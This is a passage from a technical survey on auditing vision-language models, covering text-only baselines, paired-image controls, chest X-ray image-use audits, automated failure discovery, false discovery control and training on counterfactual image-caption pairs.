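
CLIP's low scores on these tasks are still evidence of failure, because CLIP chose badly even when the wording revealed the answer. High scores and improvements are harder to interpret, since a model can do well by learning to recognize altered captions.

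Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove this advantage. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible hard negatives for COCO photographs, and people discarded any that happened to be true. A program then balanced the remaining examples. For a correct caption t and an altered caption t′, it computed the gap in each text-only model's score:

$$g_1 = M_1(t)-M_1(t'), \qquad g_2 = M_2(t)-M_2(t')$$

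The program used the two gaps to place each example in a square divided into 100 × 100 cells. For each pair of cells opposite each other through the centre, it kept the same number of examples in both. If 30 examples lay in a cell where both models preferred the correct caption and 10 lay in the opposite cell, it would drop 20 of the 30 at random. Both text-only models scored about 50% on the 7,512 examples that remained.

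Fine-tuning CLIP on hard negatives, a popular remedy, improved accuracy much less on SugarCrepe than on older tests. On swapped captions made by the older programs, it raised accuracy to 94.5%, compared with 68.8% for CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary captions. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the figures were 76.2% and 70.8%. Most of the apparent improvement on the older tests had come from recognising badly made captions.

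But SugarCrepe is balanced only for the two models used to filter it. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested two close relatives of the grammar model on captions with an added object. They scored 88.5% and 96.6%, while the grammar model itself scored 46.2%. Length explains part of the problem. An added object makes a caption longer, which lowers its total probability under a language model, so LLaMA-13B picked the correct caption 92.0% of the time by choosing the more probable one. When the researchers averaged the log-probability over the caption's tokens, its accuracy fell to 16.3%.

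Udandarao and colleagues also trained captioning models and tested them without images. After further training on COCO, the best model averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP ViT-B/32. Koishigarina and colleagues also used COCO to improve CLIP's attribute binding, so part of their gain on SugarCrepe may come from learning how COCO captions are usually worded.

### Correcting scores for common captions

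A generative model can score a caption by the probability of writing it for a given image, but this favours common captions. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, correct for this by dividing by the caption's probability without regard to the image:

$$\text{score}(t,i)=\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

Here α runs from 0, for no correction, to 1, for a full correction. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if pictures that fit a given caption look the same in training and testing:

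$$P_{\text{test}}(t\mid i)\ \propto\ P(t\mid i)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

If every caption is equally likely to be correct in the test, $P_{\text{test}}(t)$ is constant and α should be 1. If captions are as common in the test as in training, the ratio of their test probability to their training probability is 1 and α should be 0. To estimate P(t), Lin and colleagues gave the model one to three images of random noise, which worked about as well as averaging over thousands of training images.

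Suppose a picture shows a cow on a beach. A model gives "a cow on a beach" a probability of 0.02 and "a cow in a field" 0.03, but with noise images the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01. Without correction, the field caption scores higher. Correcting with α = 1 divides each caption's probability by its probability with noise images, which gives 20 for the beach and 3 for the field, so the beach caption scores higher.

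The table shows results for BLIP, which can also write captions.

| Test | Noise instead of the image | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, shuffled Flickr captions | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44.5% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| Winoground, text score | – | 27.5% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet classification | – | 18.6% | 36.2% |

On ARO, BLIP could tell the correct caption from shuffled ones with almost no information from the image. The full correction also lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe, where common wording evidently still helped to identify the right caption. On Winoground, each caption is correct for one of the two images, so always preferring the same caption is no advantage and the correction helped. With LLaVA-1.5, it raised the Winoground text score from 36.3% to 44.3%. The image score stayed at 37.0%, as expected, because it compares two images for the same caption,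 and P(t) is the same for both.

### Questions that don't need the picture

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports how 22 language models scored on six visual benchmarks when they were not given the pictures. Some questions required only knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska, and one asked for the shape of a "round dirt circle". On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% from the text alone, compared with 44.4% for the version that received the pictures and 22.1% for guessing.

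Text-only scores also depend on the prompt. Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU when it received only the question, and 42.4% when the prompt also included two worked examples, which reduce refusals and show the expected answer format. This complicates the paper's evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into training data. The generative model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. With two examples, the language model reached 35.1%, so leaked questions may explain only part of the gap.

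The same paper introduced MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions. Its makers excluded any question that more than two of eight language models could answer, then chose from the rest by hand. The answers still had patterns. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), "yes" was the correct answer to MMStar's yes/no questions three times as often as "no". A model can learn such patterns from examples. After training on half of each of six benchmarks without the pictures, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance on the other halves.

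NaturalBench pairs images and questions so that models can't do well without the images. It uses pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2 confused, with two questions per pair written by ChatGPT. Swapping either the photograph or the question changes the correct answer. After two people checked every answer, 7,600 image-question combinations in English remained. A model gets credit for a pair of photographs only if it answers both questions correctly for both photographs, which random guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time. Without the images, GPT-3.5 couldn't beat chance, even after training. With them, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 14.8%, GPT-4o 39.6% and o3 55.1%, compared with 92.1% for people. The photographs may be especially hard for models with a CLIP image encoder, because CLIP's errors helped to select them.

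Some 2026 benchmarks are also hard to solve without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the accuracy of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the basic version of the questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that, without the images or other media, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of 522 visual reasoning tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Most of those passes were therefore probably lucky guesses.

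Repeating the test matters because a count of occasional successes can be misleading. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 46.1% of 4,751 questions correctly without the image. If five models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Missing answers also complicate the results, since GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without the image and 38% with it.

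### An audit of chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested image use more directly in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They used 2,548 yes/no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They audited five generative vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that used only the image.

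The researchers kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. One swap left the correct answer unchanged, and the other reversed it. The last two columns show how often each system changed an answer that had been correct for the original X-ray.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
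| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma, 27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med, 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4, 119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both swaps, so the changes didn't follow the finding. The other three vision-language models clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their original answers when the correct answer was reversed.

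A high text-only score shows that a benchmark is weak, not that the models tested on it ignore the image. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". It beat Gemma 4, which used the X-rays, by 4.5 points. On questions that required the X-ray, Gemma 4 was 10.4 points better in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases.

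Removing the image doesn't settle whether a model uses it either. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that had used the X-rays either answered "no" to questions about findings or didn't answer. Their accuracy then depended only on how often "no" was correct.

The swaps have a different weakness, because two patients' X-rays differ in many ways. A model might respond to a medical device that often accompanies a condition rather than to the condition. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the three models' correct answers, while a box of the same size in a far corner changed 3.0% to 9.8%. The models made some use of the marked regions, but the test may understate how much they used the finding, because many findings extend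 beyond the marked box. Two radiologists who reviewed 120 boxes judged only 58 and 47 accurate.

### What paired images cancel

The two images in a minimal pair are much more alike than X-rays of different patients, and comparing their scores cancels any constant preference for one text. Suppose a model scores "a cow in a field" 0.05 higher than "a cow on a beach" before the picture has any effect, and the picture adds 0.02 to the correct caption. The field caption then leads by 0.07 on the field image and by 0.03 on the beach image, and subtracting one lead from the other removes the 0.05 and leaves 0.04, which comes only from the pictures.

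| | "a cow in a field" | "a cow on a beach" | Field minus beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a field | 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Same cow on a beach | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Difference between the pictures | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

A test with only the field picture would score both this model and a text-only model at 100%. With both pictures, each model gets one right and one wrong, so it fails the pair. The last column distinguishes the two models. The difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the pictures, because the preference of 0.05 appears in both rows and cancels. A text-only model would have a difference of zero.

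Pair accuracy stops a text preference from earning credit, but it doesn't subtract that preference, so a strong one can still hide what the model detected. *NaturalBench* reports biases towards "yes" and towards option B, and measures their effect by adjusting the threshold between two answers so that the model must answer differently for the two images. With this adjustment, the share of questions answered correctly for both images rose from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o. Chance accuracy also rises, from 25% to 50%, because only two combinations of answers remain. The adjustment requires knowing which images form a pair, so it isn't available in ordinary use.

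Pairing doesn't cancel the effects of anything else that changes with the intended factor. If the beach picture came from an image editor, its smoother texture or altered lighting could also produce the 0.04. Udandarao and colleagues note that in some tests only the wrong image came from a generator, so a model can use that difference to tell it from the right one.

### Class names, prompts and answer formats

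Both images in a pair use the same text, but the wording can still affect whether an edit changes the answer. Suppose CLIP scores the correct class 0.02 higher than the next class. A background change that reduces this margin by 0.015 won't change the prediction. If a vaguer class name makes the initial margin only 0.01, the same reduction will change the prediction.

Prompt wording can have a large effect on contrastive models. On Waterbirds and CounterAnimal, more specific class names or a larger set of templates can make CLIP look much less dependent on backgrounds. Averaging templates helps less with an ambiguous name such as "crane", because every template contains the same word.

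With generative models, the wording can also determine whether the tester gets a usable answer. In the X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues tried a shorter prompt that no longer asked for a one-word answer. Gemma 4 then gave a usable answer to only 54.2% of the 452 questions, and LLaVA-Med to 1.5%. LLaVA-Med had always answered "yes" to the original prompt, but now the program that read its answers recorded only "no", which it took from phrases such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Rephrasing the question as one for a radiologist had less effect. The share of correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden went from 29.8% to 28.2% for Gemma 4 and from 17.5% to 22.4% for Qwen3-VL.

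A bias towards "yes" can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often "yes" is correct. LLaVA-Med always answered "yes" to questions about whether a finding was present, which gave it 59.7% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Object hallucination tests such as POPE avoid this problem by using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes/no questions and randomised the order of the options, so that a preference for one position would not favour the correct or the usual count. Asking models to write the number instead of choosing it lowered average accuracy on altered pictures by only 2.7 points.

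### Context in gender-bias tests

A person's surroundings can distort tests of social bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four collections of real photographs labelled by gender, in which women and men appear in different contexts. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture could predict the person's gender 71% to 81% of the time.

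For generative models, the researchers asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured bias as the difference in "yes" answers between photographs of men and women. For contrastive models, they searched for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and measured how unevenly the top 1,000 results were split by gender. They then repeated the tests after altering the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender. If M is the original bias score and M′ the new one, the relative change is

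$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|$$

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by an average of 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision and 16.6% for CLIP ViT-B/32. Slightly blurring the background had the largest effects among the weak edits, up to 175% for a generative model and 43% for a CLIP-style one. Hiding objects also changed the ranking of models. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased.

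A small change in a score can be a large percentage change when the original score is small. Suppose men received "yes" answers 1 percentage point more often than women, and after blurring, women received them 0.75 points more often than men. The gap would have moved by only 1.75 points, but the relative change would be 175%. For generative models, Hirota and colleagues excluded original gaps below half a point, but this doesn't remove the problem, since a 1-point gap would still be included.

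Changing the brightness usually had much smaller effects, so the shifts aren't just a reaction to any alteration. The shifts show that the scores depend partly on context, but they don't show which score is closer to the model's true gender bias. Showing the same person in different settings, as Thoughtworks did, measures the effect of context more directly. Hirota and colleagues avoided image generators because these can introduce biases of their own.

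### Controls to report

A sound audit should report enough for readers to rule out these explanations:

- The text-only score, including that of a model trained on part of the benchmark, and the score for always giving the same answer. Refusals and empty answers belong in a separate count.
- Pair accuracy and how often the model repeats an answer across a pair, alongside accuracy on single images.
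- The effect of a change that should not matter, such as a same-answer swap, a mask elsewhere in the image, or a pass through the image editor without a requested edit.
- How often each answer is correct, how the options were ordered, and balanced accuracy if "yes" and "no" are unequal.
- Results for several prompts and class names, including the range as well as the average.
- How the captions were made and filtered. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and altered captions from the same source, using several of each, and not relying on one model to filter them.
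- A check of whether the answer options alone are enough. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, removes the question but keeps the image and the options.
- The original size of any bias score, with its uncertainty and its sensitivity to objects and backgrounds.

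## Finding failures automatically and describing them in words

A tester must decide what to edit before running these controls, and people usually test factors they already suspect, such as backgrounds. Automated methods look for failures nobody suspected and describe each one in a sentence that someone can then check, such as "fails on dog sleds when the dogs are not huskies".

Describing a classifier's errors in words doesn't show what causes them. Suppose a classifier misses most of the sleds pulled by schnauzers. The breed may be the cause, but those photographs may also show less snow. Testing whether the breed is responsible requires new images in which the breed changes and little else does.

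### Grouping errors and naming the groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the first method that both groups a classifier's errors and describes the groups in words. It has three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns each labelled test image into a vector z.
2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups with similar vectors, correct labels and predictions.
3. CLIP's text encoder finds the phrase that best describes what sets each group apart.

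In the second step, the fit between an image and group j is

$$P(S_j)\;P(z\mid S_j)\;P(y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the group's share of the images, y the correct label and ŷ the classifier's prediction. A larger γ gives groups with more uniform errors, and a smaller γ gives groups that look more alike.

For the third step, Domino takes the average vector of the group and subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding t has the highest value of

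$$t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{group}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

For a group of missed dog sleds, the subtraction removes what all dog sleds have in common. The remaining direction may lie close to "schnauzer".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known failure, using photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Domino found the right group in only 36% of them, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of failure. On failures caused by a correlation, which include shortcuts, simply sorting the images by correct and predicted class worked better than Domino's grouping step. This makes sense because if a bird classifier relies on the sky, for example, nearly all its false alarms will show sky.

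Domino also has to choose from a fixed list of phrases. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, mention a 2024 alternative that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a statistical check. It scores how strongly each image or object matches a proposed description, and keeps the description only if the error rate rises with the strength of the match. For example, the error rate might be 10% for weak matches to "schnauzers pulling a sled", 25% for moderate matches and 60% for strong ones. Such a rise is better evidence than a high error rate in one group, which may come from faulty grouping. But the error rate would rise in the same way if the schnauzer images had less snow and the missing snow caused the errors.

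### Testing descriptions with edited images

Prabhu and colleagues object that methods like Domino explain failures without testing the explanations. These methods also examine only errors, although a shortcut can produce right answers too. LANCE instead edits photographs and measures the effect. The procedure is as follows:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one of five things in the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the type of image (such as a photograph or a painting). Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for this on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.
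3. A text filter drops the edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the class name or to the words they replace.
4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, finds settings that reproduce the original photograph, then generates it again with the altered caption. Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the rest of the picture similar.
5. The program tries several editing strengths and uses CLIP's directional similarity to choose among them. It also requires the result to match the new caption better than the old one, again according to CLIP.

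In a sample of 500 captions, 89% of the edits made the requested type of change. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images on a scale from 1 to 5. The images averaged 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for avoiding unnecessary changes and 3.7 for showing the requested change. Background edits averaged 3.3 on the last measure, partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region, but they had the largest average effect on the models' confidence.

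The main test used 15 ImageNet classes for which ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on context. The last column of the table gives the drop from original to edited images, measured on the logit scale used for effective robustness.

| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Edited | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.4 | 0.44 |
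| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% | 8.0 | 0.32 |

CLIP lost the most percentage points, but LANCE doesn't establish that it is more sensitive to these edits than ImageNet classifiers are. CLIP started from 56% accuracy, compared with 80% for ResNet-50, and on the logit scale its drop was about the same as ResNet-50's and smaller than ViT-B's. Prabhu and colleagues had only about 780 edited images, so sampling alone gives CLIP's accuracy on them a standard error of nearly 2 points. Using CLIP to select the edits may also have affected its result.

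To draw conclusions about a class from the results, Prabhu and colleagues clustered similar word changes and looked for the clusters that changed a model's confidence most. For ResNet-50, these included changes to the breed of dog for "dog sled", the background colour for "howler monkey" and the type of vehicle for "seat belt". In one photograph, replacing huskies with schnauzers made ResNet-50 miss the sled.

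These statements are better supported than Domino's because they come from interventions, but the evidence for them is the same set of images they were drawn from. Confidence change is also measured as an absolute value, so random increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling. Some cluster will always rank first, even if no edit has a consistent effect. To confirm the statement about huskies, a tester would have to edit new photographs, try several breeds and count how often the answer changes.

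### Sentences that CLIP confuses

An automated search can also start from text. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) looked for pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but that CLIP's text encoder encodes almost identically, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". Their system, MultiMon, compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It discards the pairs that a second, text-only encoder scores as too similar, then keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

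GPT-4 then reads these pairs, describes general patterns and writes new pairs for each pattern. It found 14 patterns, including failures to distinguish negation, quantities and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. Without the original pairs, language models came up with only 2 of the 14 patterns, so the descriptions didn't just repeat what the models already knew about CLIP.

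Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, so its mistakes can carry over to their pictures. Tong and colleagues used 100 of the new pairs as prompts, dividing them among Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% for pairs made from randomly chosen sentences. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures without knowing which set they came from.

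The pictures are stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because two embeddings can be very similar and still contain the information that distinguishes them, as Koishigarina and colleagues' probes showed for swapped attributes. But CLIP doesn't explain every wrong picture. DeepFloyd, a generator with a different text encoder, failed on 70.8% of a set of MultiMon's sentences, and DALL-E 3 failed on 69.3%. These sentences came from the paper's examples of failures, so the rates don't apply to prompts in general, but they suggest that many of the sentences are hard for image generators of any kind.

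### Using the model's own explanation

A generative vision-language model can supply the hypothesis itself. If it says that it recognised a racket by its strings, a tester can replace the strings with a solid surface and ask again. In EDCT-Bench, Ding and colleagues automated this. A language model picks two visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes them one after the other. After each edit, the tested model answers and explains again. A language model then judges whether the new answer fits the edited picture (AC) and whether the new explanation does (EF), giving each a 1 or a 0. The score for edit i is

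$$\text{CCS}_i=\text{AC}_i\cdot\text{EF}_i$$

so the model has to pass both checks. In the racket example, the model failed because it repeated its answer and still cited the strings.

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and three-dimensional layout. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60, and the others scored 0.44 to 0.57. Explanations usually scored lower than answers. After one edit, Gemini's answer was consistent with the picture 71% of the time and its explanation 61%. Models sometimes updated the answer but kept citing evidence that was no longer in the picture.

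The automatic judgments agreed well with people's. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and EDCT matched 83 of those 88. The averages still depend on which language model runs the test, so small differences between the tested models' scores mean little. Switching from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini's score from 0.61 to 0.53 with the same image editor. The effect was larger in an earlier version with 120 examples, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), where Gemini scored 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro running the test and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B. The language model both designs the edits and judges the results, so the lower scores may reflect harder edits, stricter judging or both.

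EDCT can't reveal that a model relied on something its explanation left out. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* covers this case by having a separate model choose a small object to remove, whether or not the explanation mentions it. The test then asks whether explanations mention the object more often when removing it has a larger effect on the answer. If $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and $m_i$ is 1 when either explanation mentions the object and 0 otherwise, the score is

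$$\text{vCCT}=\text{corr}(d_i,\,m_i)$$

A score of 0 means that mentions have no linear relation to the effect.

The test covered eight open generative models and about 5,300 image pairs from two datasets. Scores on the two datasets averaged 0.30 and 0.26 when the models answered first and explained afterwards, but 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first. The difference persisted on examples where both methods gave the same original answer. Written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to which objects affected the answer, at least for these models with their built-in reasoning modes off.

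A simpler score in the same study makes the models look much better, with averages from 0.90 to 0.95. It counts a failure only when the answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object, and most answers didn't change. Where removing an object flipped only 9.4% of answers, the score could not have fallen below 0.906 even if the model had never mentioned the object.

Both tests produce findings about individual images. If a model ignores a racket's missing strings in one picture, a tester still has to check whether it does so for rackets in general.

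### Agents and searches

Newer systems repeat the cycle of proposing and testing. Li and colleagues built SAIA, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that can query the model under test, generate and edit images, and look up the highest-scoring images. Once it reaches a conclusion, another copy of Claude writes prompts for new images with and without the supposed cue. If the model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again. In one case, its first hypothesis was that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, but it then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear.

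Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops unless the bird is on a beach. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competing method's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. They also made ten models that depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that required either one, probably because it stopped searching once it had found the first.

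SAIA reported that CLIP scores pictures higher for "teacher" when the setting is a classroom and for "scientist" when it is a traditional laboratory. These effects may be shortcuts, or they may be reasonable uses of context, since little about a person's appearance shows that they teach. A higher score also might not change which of several descriptions CLIP chooses.

Another approach trains a model to ask hard questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions for the model under test, and a third model checks the questions and answers. The reward for a question is

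$$R=\Delta\,V\,(1-C)-(1-V)$$

where V is 1 if the question is valid, C is 1 if the answer is correct, and Δ is higher for questions unlike earlier ones. The questioner therefore earns most for valid, varied questions that the other model gets wrong. A language model then sorts the questions by the skills they require.

Evaluating such a search depends heavily on the judge. Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the final scores, and it agreed with people on whether an answer was wrong in 75% of cases. If a model errs on a third of questions, a judge that accepted every answer would be right 67% of the time. The skill labels describe what the questions ask for, which may not be what caused the errors. For example, a wrong answer to a counting question may come from a hidden object or a strong association.

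*VLTest* (2026) can identify causes more precisely because it changes both the image and the question. It compares the four combinations of original and altered images and questions to find failures that appear only when both change. Its confirmation step rejected 22.5% of candidate failures. People agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures its default version reported, depending on the test.

### Failures that remain hidden

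Most of these methods can find only failures that can be described in words. LANCE can only make changes that a caption can express, so it may miss an unusual curve or a faint pattern of light. SpurLens is similarly limited to cues that GPT-4 proposes. DASH avoids this by returning clusters of photographs, but a person then has to work out what the photographs in each cluster have in common. An agent may also be biased towards familiar explanations. SAIA did worse on artificial models with unusual dependencies, such as one that recognised aprons better on men than on women, and Li and colleagues suspect that its language model was biased towards the usual association.

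Methods that use CLIP or a similar model can miss the same things that model misses. Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings, LANCE uses CLIP to select edits, and SAIA's artificial models mostly use SigLIP, another contrastive model, to detect the planted attribute. This matters less when CLIP relies on a cue than when it misses a difference. If snow raises CLIP's score for "polar bear", its embeddings must contain some information about snow, so Domino might find the cue. But if CLIP barely distinguishes a dog with five legs from one with four, Domino will probably put them in the same group. MultiMon's second encoder helps, because pairs on which the two models disagree can reveal differences that one of them misses.

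### False discoveries

An automated method can test hundreds of sentences, and some false ones will pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a false sentence, the probability of accepting at least one in m independent tests of false sentences is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this as more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100.

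For an audit, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported failures that are false, is more useful than the false positive rate of each test. Suppose an agent tests 100 sentences describing possible CLIP failures, of which 5 are true, and each test accepts a true sentence 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The agent would accept about 4 true sentences and nearly 5 false ones, so more than half of its reported failures would be false.

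Researchers recognised this danger before CLIP existed. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) searched for groups of data on which a model does badly, and used a statistical budget to limit false discoveries. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) notes that a stricter limit also makes the search miss more real failures.

Recent methods based on language models often lack such a safeguard. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on text and image generators, with tasks such as finding when a generator favours cats of a certain colour. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rate was at least 40% for every method and close to 100% for some. Rates may differ for models that interpret images, but searches for failures in those models rely on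 similar judgments by a language model.

The remedy that Madras and colleagues tested separates searching from confirming. The method spends half of its queries finding patterns and the other half testing them on new outputs. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the pattern isn't real. The method converts p into an e-value, which is larger when the evidence is stronger:

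$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. One advantage of e-values is that a tester can multiply the results of successive rounds. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α, the method accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

$$E_{(k)}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

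Here $E_{(k)}$ is the k-th largest e-value and K is the maximum number of patterns the tester planned for. With K = 20 and a target of 10%, accepting only one pattern requires an e-value of at least 200, but accepting five requires each to have an e-value of at least 40.

This lowered the false discovery rate to around the target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, loses fewer true discoveries because it sets K to the number of patterns it actually tested. To make this valid, its standard version shows the searching agent only a rough category for each result, so the agent can't use the exact evidence to steer the search.

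A statistical correction can't repair a biased test. If an image editor puts every schnauzer on a muddy track and every husky on snow, thousands of new images will make it look more certain that the model's failures depend on breed, even if they actually depend on the background.

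## Training on counterfactual image-text pairs

Once an audit has confirmed a failure, developers can train a model on the same kinds of edited images and captions. The model then usually does better on those kinds of edits, but fewer papers test whether it also does better on others.

### How a hard negative changes the loss

Ordinary contrastive training rarely penalises a model for relying on context, and seldom teaches binding, because the other captions in a batch are too different from the correct one. A model can usually match a photograph of a polar bear on snow with its caption just by detecting the snow. Similarly, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that captions like "a dog not on the grass" are rare on the web, so a model can reach a low loss by matching content words alone.

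Le and colleagues measured how much harder it is for models to tell the correct match from an edited alternative than from a random one. CLIP and two other models scored the correct match far above a random alternative from COCO, but its margin over an edited alternative was much smaller and often negative.

A hard negative adds such an alternative to the loss. If $h_i$ is the similarity of image i to an altered version of its caption, the loss for that image becomes

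$$-\ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(h_i/\tau)}$$

Suppose the polar bear photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.15 to each of the 32,767 other captions in the batch, and τ is 0.01. The loss is about 0.01, which leaves the model almost nothing to correct. Adding the caption "a polar bear on grass", with a similarity of 0.29, raises the loss to 0.32. The loss falls below 0.02 if the model lowers that similarity to 0.25.

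### Altered captions and matching images

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) introduced NegCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP with altered captions. An altered caption is never the right answer for any image, so the model can lower the loss by learning to recognize altered captions without using the image. This weakness is consistent with NegCLIP's small gains on SugarCrepe.

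Adding an image that matches the altered caption removes this shortcut, because each caption is then right for one image and wrong for the other. COCO-Counterfactuals contains 34,820 such image-caption pairs, in which the captions for the two versions of a scene differ in one noun. Le and colleagues used them to train CLIP with its usual loss, which contrasts the two versions of a scene only if they are in the same batch.

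The table gives average retrieval scores on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and average zero-shot accuracy on six classification datasets.

| Training pairs | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| 13,928 real | 89.1% | 78.9% |
| 13,928, half of them counterfactual | 89.1% | 79.5% |
| 34,820, 60% of them counterfactual | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| 41,784, 67% of them counterfactual | 89.4% | 78.8% |

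Real photographs alone produced nearly all of the retrieval gain. With the same amount of data, counterfactual pairs added 0.6 points to classification, and about three-quarters of that came from one dataset, CIFAR-100. But retrieval on held-out counterfactual pairs improved by an average of 24% relative to its starting level. Removing the pairs that annotators had matched to the wrong caption made almost no difference. Le and colleagues take this to mean that training tolerates noisy data, but it could also mean that the exact edits contributed little to these scores.

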